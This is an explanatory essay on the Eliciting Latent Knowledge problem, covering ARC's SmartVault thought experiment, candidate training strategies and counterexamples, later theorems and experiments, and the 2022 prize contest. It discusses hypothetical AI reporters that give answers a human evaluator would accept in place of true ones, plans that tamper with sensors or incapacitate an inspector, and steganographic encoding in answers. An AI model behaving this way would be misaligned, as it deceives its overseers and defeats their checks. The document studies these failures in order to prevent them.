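# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: getting AI models to report what they actually believe

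## What is the problem, and why might a model not report what it knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. "Latent" knowledge is information about the world that the system represents internally but doesn't necessarily reveal in its output. For example, a model that forecasts video may need to track events that never appear on screen to forecast well, but its training doesn't require it to report them.

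Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers commonly train a system by rewarding results that look good to them. If the system understands the situation better than they do, some results may look good but be very bad, and the difference may show only in the system's internal state. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem under this name in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

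### The vault and its camera

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera. The building has many actuators that could stop even very sophisticated thieves, but the owners do not know how to operate them well, so they build an AI to do it.

The first step is to train a *predictor*, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People then watch predicted videos and judge them good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. Another model learns to predict these judgments. Finally, a search procedure goes through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best score.

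The search only compares predicted videos, so nothing in this arrangement measures whether the diamond is there. Suppose one action sequence traps the thief, while another lets him tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and walk out with the real one. (The photograph comes from Astral Codex Ten's plain-language retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022).) Both videos show a diamond on a pedestal, so both score well, and the search may pick either one without the system having any wish to deceive. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano made the stronger point that a faked scene can look much better than any available real future, in which case the search will favor the fake. The owners can't catch the trick by reading through the actions either, because the most useful sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

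More cameras, cameras that watch other cameras, and more attentive evaluators would all help. ARC considers these precautions sensible but does not rely on them, because a capable enough system with a complicated enough plan may get past any given set of sensors. Whether it will is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance. Even a human inspector who walks into the vault is only one more sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. ARC also dislikes the idea of owners continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The owners could refuse to build an AI that selects plans they cannot understand, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems will work so well that somebody will build them anyway.

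The proposed alternative is to ask the predictor, which must already hold the missing information in some form. It could not correctly forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft unless its computation somehow reflected the tampering. If the evaluators could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

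### Two reporters with the same score

To make such questions possible, ARC adds a second output, called the *reporter*, to the predictor's network. The network first infers what is happening, then generates a video from that. The reporter uses the same inference to generate an answer to a question instead. The remaining problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

ARC's baseline is the obvious method of training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. In the training scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell everything that happened from the video and the actions. The AI sometimes tries to tamper with a sensor, but always clumsily enough for the evaluators to notice. The developers hope a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot follow. ARC finds this plausible at first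 sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

To see how it could fail, ARC imagines a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node has a probability distribution given the nodes that point to it. Some nodes might represent broad facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others small details, such as the voltage on a single wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes how probable each combination of values is for the remaining nodes, and uses the result to get a distribution for the rest of the video. ARC assumes that the people who label the training scenes also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one.

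The two nets can describe the same diamond in different terms. In ARC's example, the human has one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each is whatever is at that position. Translation is easy in this case, because one can find the position that holds the diamond, check which of the human's options covers it, and set the human's node to that option. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning this kind of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Learning the mapping becomes much harder under *ontology mismatch*, where the AI's variables do not correspond to human concepts at all.

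A *direct translator* is a reporter that performs the translation, filling in the human's variables with what the human ought to believe. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, fills in the variables with what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

In an ordinary scene, a thief enters, a door locks in front of him and he leaves with nothing. The predictor's nodes place the diamond at the coordinates of the pedestal. The direct translator looks up those coordinates, finds that they lie inside the vault, and answers that the diamond is safe. The human simulator gives the same answer because a person watching the forecast video would see the diamond and the thief leaving without it, and would say the diamond is safe.

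In a theft that no human could detect, the predictor's nodes place the diamond in the robber's pack, outside the building, and also represent the tampering that keeps a diamond on the screen. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from those nodes and answers that it is gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, because the video again shows a diamond on a pedestal and a person would see nothing wrong in the list of actions.

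| Scene | Where the predictor places the diamond | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief fails | On the pedestal | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Clumsy tampering | In the robber's pack | Diamond, with obvious signs of a trick | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| Undetectable theft | In the robber's pack | Diamond, nothing suspicious | Gone | Safe | No |

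The two reporters disagree only in the last row, and the baseline cannot train on that row because nobody could label it correctly. The direct translator computes a function T(s) of the predictor's internal state s, and the human simulator computes a function H(v) of the video and actions v that a person sees. The developers chose training scenes in which human judgment is always correct, so T(s) = H(v) = the label in every one. Any loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both reporters. This means the data do not steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network step by step to lower the loss, toward one reporter over the other. If training produces the human simulator, any tampering good enough to fool the owners will still score well in the search.

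Labeling errors make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator. Suppose a trick fooled the labeler in one of 10,000 training scenes. The direct translator gives the true answer in that scene and is penalized, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and keeps a perfect score. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved formal versions of both points, including an impossibility theorem that holds even when the training feedback is perfect.

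ARC nevertheless sets labeling errors aside, because it sees several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them. Developers could penalize only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative, train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. A training method that favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a small number of mistakes. The tie is the more basic problem, since it would remain even if every label were correct.

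### The builder and the breaker

ARC works on the problem through a game between a *builder*, who proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker*, who tries to describe a conceivable case in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. One such *counterexample* is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely it may be.

In the first round, the builder proposed the baseline strategy of training on questions that people can answer confidently. The breaker supplied a test case in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder then described the reporter the strategy should produce in that case, the direct translator, and the breaker described a bad reporter that would do equally well in training, the human simulator. At this point the builder can object that the case is impossible and press the breaker for details until a contradiction appears. The breaker must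 find another case if the objection succeeds; otherwise, the builder must find another strategy. The baseline failed, and ARC played many more rounds, later inviting outsiders to join through a prize contest.

Builders sometimes win an exchange. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the whole physical world at the level of atoms. The story was inconsistent because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, though a messier version survived. Breakers also have limits on what they may propose. ARC sets aside a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", because it thinks ordinary methods for keeping models simple would prevent this.

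To win, the breaker must show that the model gave a bad answer while knowing better, which comes down to three claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people readily grasp, and the case should be a central one. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not.
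- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The undetectable theft meets all three conditions. The predictor's forecast depends on the diamond having left the room, and "Is the diamond in the room?" is a straightforward question.

A solution also has to use about as much computation as the original system needs, and leave that system about as good at its original task. Otherwise developers would have a reason not to use it.

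### Is the standard too strict, and is "knowledge" too vague?

Christiano reports that many people who hear about this method think his task is impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. A more practical objection is that researchers should rank training strategies by how much they are likely to reduce the risk, rather than reject one over a case that may never arise.

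*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. ARC has at least two. The first is that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI surpasses that level, especially if it depends on the AI being unable to outwit people, and there may be little warning and little time to find a replacement. The second is that assuming the worst can speed up research. Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than establishing how it behaves in practice, and a method that must work everywhere must also work in toy cases simple enough to reason about on paper.

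ARC also uses this second reason to defend the Bayes net. It agrees that no real neural network works so neatly. But a messy network will probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and ARC sees no reason why messiness should make honesty easier to train.

I think these replies justify using the standard to choose what to work on. They do not show that the baseline will fail on any real system, and a counterexample does not establish how likely a failure is. ARC acknowledges that easy questions might be enough. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work will matter, and he recommended pursuing theoretical and empirical work in parallel.

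The other objection is that the problem depends on the word "knows", which nobody has defined. ARC concedes that it has no formal definition and does not expect one until the problem is solved. It replies that the existing counterexamples do not need one, because every strategy so far has failed in cases where the AI obviously knows. ARC says that by the time people are seriously arguing over whether the AI "really knew", researchers will have made a lot of progress.

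ARC offers some informal signs that a model knows a fact. The most substantial is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is why the model performs well. In the vault example, the nodes that represent the diamond's position track the real diamond, which is why the predictor forecasts accurately. ARC treats such signs as strong evidence of knowledge but does not claim they are necessary, and it admits that a model might show all of them and still intuitively not know the fact.

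Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, go further for one kind of system, the large language model. They propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: what researchers read off the representation should mostly be true, on subjects where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: a high degree of belief in a statement should go with a low one in its negation, and rewording a statement should not change the result.
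- Uniformity: the model should encode truth in the same way across subjects, whether cities or numbers.
- Use: the model should draw on the representation in producing its output, so that altering the representation changes the output in a fitting way.

Accuracy and coherence are both matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither is enough alone to show that a representation tracks truth. Accuracy can only be tested on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence does not rule these out either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent. The human simulator poses the same problem, because a representation of what people think would pass any accuracy test people could write.

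The standards also show a weakness in ARC's reply. The reply works well for the diamond, where the predictor clearly depends on the fact at issue. But Herrmann and Levinstein leave open that a language model may have no representation that meets their standards, and they doubt that talking about its beliefs would help much in that case. If the model has nothing like a belief about a question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the AI has a causal model of the world from the start, and they call an answer honest if it is the one that the causal model makes most probable.

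### What ARC expected in 2021

Christiano and his co-authors on the ARC report did not all agree on the odds of solving ELK. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that it can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the outlook. In his earlier essay, he had given a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for alignment in general with no plausible story of how it would fail.

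ARC's optimism came partly from its own progress. It at first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator. By the time it published, several of its ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and it was no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult.

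## Can rewarding correct answers produce an honest reporter?

The baseline strategy fails because its training set contains only scenes that people understand, and in those scenes the human simulator answers as well as the direct translator. The obvious fix is to add scenes that would fool a person watching the video and get correct labels for them some other way. The human simulator would then earn less reward than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of building such a training set. Each ruled out the previous dishonest reporter, but the breaker then found a better-informed one.

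### The operator labels the scene

The simplest change is to have a trusted person operate the vault's actuators by hand and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows the plan, then labels the scene.

In ARC's example, a person who looked could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the same wrong answer and loses reward.

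The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter does the best inference it can with human concepts, so it finds number 9. It errs in training only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator errs in those scenes too, so the two reporters again score equally in training. Their answers differ once the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something no human knows. ARC imagines one that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

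### AI assistants extend human understanding

If the problem is gaps in human knowledge, developers could try to close them with AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. The operator could then use this better understanding to plan and to label training data. ARC mentions debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways to train trustworthy assistants. Roughly speaking, all three break a task into smaller parts until a person can check each one. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they work, to see whether a difficulty would remain even then.

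The remaining difficulty is the resources that training would require. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictor's forecasts, even if nobody could follow them, while science improves human understanding in steps that people can follow. The two routes may therefore need different amounts of resources to reach the same knowledge. ARC compares a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could need far more compute to train.

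A solution to ELK is allowed to use only a little more computation than the original system, so the assistants may run out of computation before people understand everything the predictor represents. A reporter that reasons as well as possible from what the assistants taught people would pass every training question. It would still miss tampering that relies on what people had not been taught.

In *ELK prize results*, a report on its contest for proposed solutions, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that by "human simulator" it usually means a simulator of the limit of a process in which AI helps people train an AI that helps people train the next one. ARC concedes that such a reporter might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but says that showing either would take a new argument.

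### People adopt the best predictive model

The last proposal skips the slow work of science and searches directly for a better model of the world. ARC calls the method *imitative generalization*, and it has three steps:

1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting a given change.
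3. Search the space for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains that people can only train a model on questions they can answer, so imitative generalization would give the overseer the model's knowledge instead. It would also address the problem of limited computing power, since people would get the best net that the available computing power can find, including nets they could never have worked out themselves. The operator would then use that net to run the vault and label the scenes.

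In the counterexample, the best net may contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". ARC would like the search to add facts about transistors and keep the nodes for everyday objects. But the search rewards only good forecasts of the video, so it can drop those nodes. People using a net without them could forecast the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

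In the standard example of ontology mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects and the AI thinks in terms of atoms. ARC finds this example useful as an illustration but unlikely to occur. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do, for example by making long-term predictions from principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are not recognizable abstractions at all. It points to large language models, which contain many internal structures that researchers don't recognize, along with some that they do. ARC leaves open whether these models mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet.

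ARC thinks the problem may be solvable even if an AI's concepts don't match ours. It imagines that aliens who are simulating our universe give us their code and the program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But people who could watch it run, and see themselves walking around on the screen, might work out within a few years which parts of the code correspond to which everyday things. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it.

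To train a reporter, however, developers would need a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any net, and ARC has none. Without one, developers have only a net that forecasts well and some labeled scenes, which aren't enough to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

ARC calls finding this correspondence *ontology identification*. It focused on this problem because the problem remained even when ARC assumed trustworthy assistants, a successful search and perfect labels. ARC did not claim that this was the whole problem. A predictor might also contain learned processes that pursue their own goals, and ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

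### What the 2026 theorem rules out

In all these proposals, an evaluator judges the answers, and training rewards agreement with the evaluator. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved limits on what such rewards can achieve. They represent training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward.

One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, E a human engineer's verdict, and D the agent's answer. The agent gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the value of Y it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the value of E it considers most probable. The evaluation simulator generalizes ARC's human simulator to any source of feedback.

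Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. In that case, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

The first negative result (Theorem 5.1) concerns *learnable mistakes*, which are cases where, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug. An agent that has noticed this can predict that the engineer will approve code containing the bug, and it earns the reward only by saying the code is correct. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward is therefore dishonest. The proof assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

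A few predictable labeling errors are more harmful than a larger number of random ones. If the engineer occasionally presses the wrong key, the truth is still the best guess about what the label will be, so honest answers still get the most reward on average.

In the second negative result (Theorem 5.2), the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive. As with ARC's two reporters, an agent that always tries to match the engineer's judgment gives the same answers in training as one that tries to match the truth, but opposite answers on the deceptive code. The agent that matches the engineer therefore has a perfect training record, and a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce it.

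The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it, whereas learnable mistakes make it certain. The theorem also relies on a strong assumption, indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that assumption, the possibility of a dishonest agent is hardly surprising. The theorem's contribution is to show that perfect labels do not remove this indifference.

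According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty, which is a broader claim than the theorem establishes. Gradient descent does not pick at random among the networks that fit the data. If developers could show that it favors honest ones, their strategy would not be indifferent, even if they rewarded only answers. A regularizer that penalized dishonest reporters would also fall outside the theorem.

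Friedl and colleagues also assume there is no ontology mismatch. In their framework, the developers and the agent use the same variables, and every question refers to exactly one of them. This strengthens the negative result in one respect, since the tie exists even when everyone shares concepts. But it doesn't address ARC's central difficulty. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

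### Early experiments on tampering

The theorem leaves open which agent real training tends to produce. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to study a version of this question. Each case comes with several measurements of some fact. In a *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger *untrusted* set, there are some cases where all the measurements are positive even though the fact is false. A method has to separate these fake successes from real ones without true labels for the untrusted set.

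One dataset turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts out containing a diamond object, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run some code. Three measurements then check the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector has rewritten the vault's code to always report a diamond's shine and description, and the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

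| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story reach its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The best technique beats the baselines but remains far from perfect |
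| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Signs of each edit in the revised text | The best technique beats the baselines but remains well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | Results of test cases | No technique beats the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a classifier that is given the true labels. Roger and colleagues describe the diamond techniques as close to this ceiling in one place and not close in another.

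The stories are most directly relevant to easy-to-hard generalization. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate successful tampering above real success. Training on cases that people could check had generalized in the wrong direction. This doesn't show that the network was simulating a human judge, since some other feature of the stories could have misled the probes.

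The technique that did best on the stories used no true labels from the untrusted set. It trained a probe to recognize cases where the measurements contradict one another, in the hope that successful tampering would look like botched tampering inside the network.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and nobody trained them to evade detection. Roger and colleagues also expected that simply asking a strong chat model would solve some of the datasets. They trained smaller models instead because they doubted asking would still work once a model understood more than people do.

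### Training across levels of oversight

Several entrants in ARC's contest proposed using a range of evaluators. Let H(1), H(2), …, H(N) be increasingly careful human evaluators, perhaps people given more and more time to investigate. Developers would train the model on all their judgments and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. But it might instead learn to imitate some evaluator H(M) who is better than any in the training set but still fallible.

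One fix is to tag each answer with the level n of the evaluator who judged it. To do well at the lower levels, the model must reproduce the mistakes those evaluators make, so it can no longer succeed by imitating a single excellent evaluator. It has to learn how judgments change with n, and the developers can then ask for answers at a very high n.

The Alignment Research Center objects that the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model the process that produced it. That process never produced a judgment with a very high n, so the model may behave badly when it encounters one, or treat the tag as an accident.

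Harris, Corra and colleagues tested a closely related method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026). They attached a description of the evaluator to every training example, then described a better evaluator when they used the model.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the slant of its answer. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which the model had never seen in training. An AI judge compared the model's answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests and rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed. The figure was 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with randomly shuffled labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, though it refused requests more often. The labels thus recovered a little under half of the even-handedness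 that the biased data had removed.

The other experiment used sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether it was correct. Pointing out an error always earned a reward of 1. Wrongly agreeing earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility", which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated this value as a percentage between 33% and 100% during training, and as 0% in the test. On average, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for training without labels, but the method worked in only six of nine training runs.

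Neither experiment is a hard test of ARC's objection. The unbiased evaluator falls between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model could interpolate. In the arithmetic task, honest answers already earned the most reward whenever s was below 1, which covers half the training range, so a label of 0% only extended a pattern the model had already seen. The developers also knew the answers to all the sums. A closer test would use training evaluators who all miss the same kind of error, then ask the model to answer for an evaluator who catches it.

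Harris and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that a model may ignore a description of an evaluator it considers implausible. They expect it to take the description at face value to some extent, because even a little information about how it will be judged is useful. They are uncertain about this and say it deserves more attention.

### Do models state the beliefs they act on?

The experiments above compare a model's output with the truth or with a standard of fairness, but honesty is a match between what a model says and what it believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder looked for that match using only the models' responses.

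Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case: one for a probability, two for a rating on a five-point scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

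Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants that they estimated for each prompt. With β above zero, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's responses did not hang together, no value of z would predict them well.

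For the most capable models, z predicted responses that Smolin and Wilder had held back, with a concordance between about 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, and chance is 0.5. They then estimated z from the stated probability alone. In the best models, this gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance they got from all the other responses together. For example, if all the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less well.

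This is good evidence that capable models usually act on the probabilities they state when nothing is at stake. It also reduces Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about whether these models have anything like beliefs to report, although Smolin and Wilder claim only that the idea of belief is useful for predicting behavior.

None of the tasks rewarded the model for misleading anyone, so they do not test a model with a reason to misreport. Even in Werewolf, a game built around deception, the model always saw the game from the position of a player who was not the werewolf. Because z comes entirely from the model's responses, it cannot reveal a belief that the model consistently conceals. A human simulator that stated what a person would believe, and based every decision on that belief, would also produce 16 responses that fit a single number, but the number would measure the person's belief rather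 than the simulator's own.

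## Can training penalize the dishonest reporter for how it computes its answers?

People can only check questions on which the direct translator and the human simulator agree, so a reporter's answers cannot show which of the two it is, but the way it computes them might. Training can add a *regularizer*, a penalty that favors one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well. It then minimizes L + R, where L is the error on the labeled questions and R is the penalty. Since L is the same for both reporters, training should settle on the one with the lower R. The task is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

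Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties. All of them fail in the worst case, though they narrow the range of situations in which training would prefer the human simulator.

### Complexity and computation time

A penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, including how each concept relates to the others, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. A translator for one question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the entire human model.

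The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's Bayes net, so it stays fixed, while the translator's complexity has no obvious limit. For example, when the question is how many people are in a room, the translation may be short if the predictor reasons about solid objects. It gets longer if the predictor reasons about molecules, then atoms, then fields, until translating is more complex than simulating a person. ARC admits that this example is unrealistic, and that the progression could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But it expects other mismatches to have a similar effect, and it thinks translation could plausibly be quite complex even for existing networks.

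Penalizing computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to do inference across the human's whole net, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. The lookup also takes longer with a bigger predictor, since a translator that must consult many of 10¹³ nodes does a lot of computation even if each step is trivial. But inference can be extremely hard, and the translator can reuse the predictor's inference, which may save more computation as the predictor grows.

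The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy inference. The human simulator can then answer them with a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor takes more. Adding very hard problems does not necessarily help. For example, neither a human nor the predictor can work out the contents of an encrypted message by looking at it, so both reporters get the question wrong. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer by human-style inference, take little computation to answer from the predictor's state, and cannot be answered by some other shortcut. ARC had no such dataset but could not rule one out.

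### Late variables, many predictors and consistency

A predictor produces its predicted video at the end of its computation. The human simulator needs that video, because its answer is whatever a person would believe after watching it. The translator can get the diamond's location from an earlier, upstream stage. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation the predictor did to produce the values the reporter reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

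Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips long afterward. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because until then it isn't clear whether a person would notice anything.

In other cases, what people will believe becomes clear before the truth does. For example, a very competent robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor can't yet predict whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that no one watching will believe he did. ARC's dishonest reporter stops as soon as it finds either an argument that the diamond will be in the room or an argument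 that people will believe it is. In the training scenes, people are always right, so this rule gives correct answers, and having two ways to stop can save computation. In the robber's case, the reporter stops at the tampering and answers that the diamond is safe.

The fourth penalty, which ARC proposed, is the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers. A translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which makes sense only if those nodes represent what the translator assumes. Most changes to the predictor's internal variables would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it would keep working with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

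The breaker defeats this by adding a check to the human simulator. The new reporter stores a description of the predictor it was trained with, simulates a person if the description matches, and outputs nonsense otherwise. It works with exactly one predictor, so its penalty is as low as possible. Storing the description adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe, such as a physics simulation in which countless atoms follow the same few laws. With such a predictor, translation is complex and slow, but the check adds little complexity or computation time, so the penalties on complexity and computation time fail as well.

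The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. People might find two scenes with nearly identical actions and videos, where tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene may be simulating a person. The human simulator handles each scene separately and doesn't check its answers for consistency. If developers choose the scenes at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other scenes its answer must fit, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Answering honestly might then be the way to pass that takes the least computation.

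The breaker responds with a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent to people. ARC suspects that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. The strategy may also take little computation, because what looks consistent depends mostly on the human's model and not on the size of the predictor. ARC calls this argument "very far from watertight".

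ARC therefore left open the ideas of penalizing computation time while training on a cleverly chosen dataset and of checking consistency. They could reinforce each other, since consistency checks are meant to make dishonesty take more computation. The counterexamples to both depend on dishonesty taking little computation, which ARC found conceivable but did not demonstrate.

### The 2022 contest

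The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then asked outsiders for ideas, offering at least $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample listed so far. The strategy had to force the breaker to assume something new about the world, but it didn't have to solve the problem. It had to handle cases where the predictor was enormous but simple to describe, where human-style inference was easy, and where no later action could reveal the tampering.

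The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. It had offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but it awarded no prize of that size. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much they converged. Several still contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

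Two proposals received only honorable mentions, and both have counterexamples. One rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same, as honest answers do. But a reporter can get that reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video. The other penalized reporters that another model could easily adapt to predict human behavior. A human simulator whose workings are deliberately scrambled would escape that penalty.

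The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward useful rather than random variation. Developers would train a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter when its answers helped. Proponents hoped that honest answers would carry the most usable information.

A reporter can also help by hiding information in its answers (*steganography*). It could transmit one bit by choosing between "The diamond is safe" and "Yes, it's safe", or make a code out of arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants proposed restricting answers to a few fixed options and requiring them to be consistent, which blocks these simple codes. But many different worlds are consistent with any video, and a reporter could describe whichever one encodes the most useful message. For example, it could vary its answers about the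 far side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. Developers could drop such irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC awarded prizes here because the counterexample requires the extra assumption that a reporter can encode information this way without too much computation.

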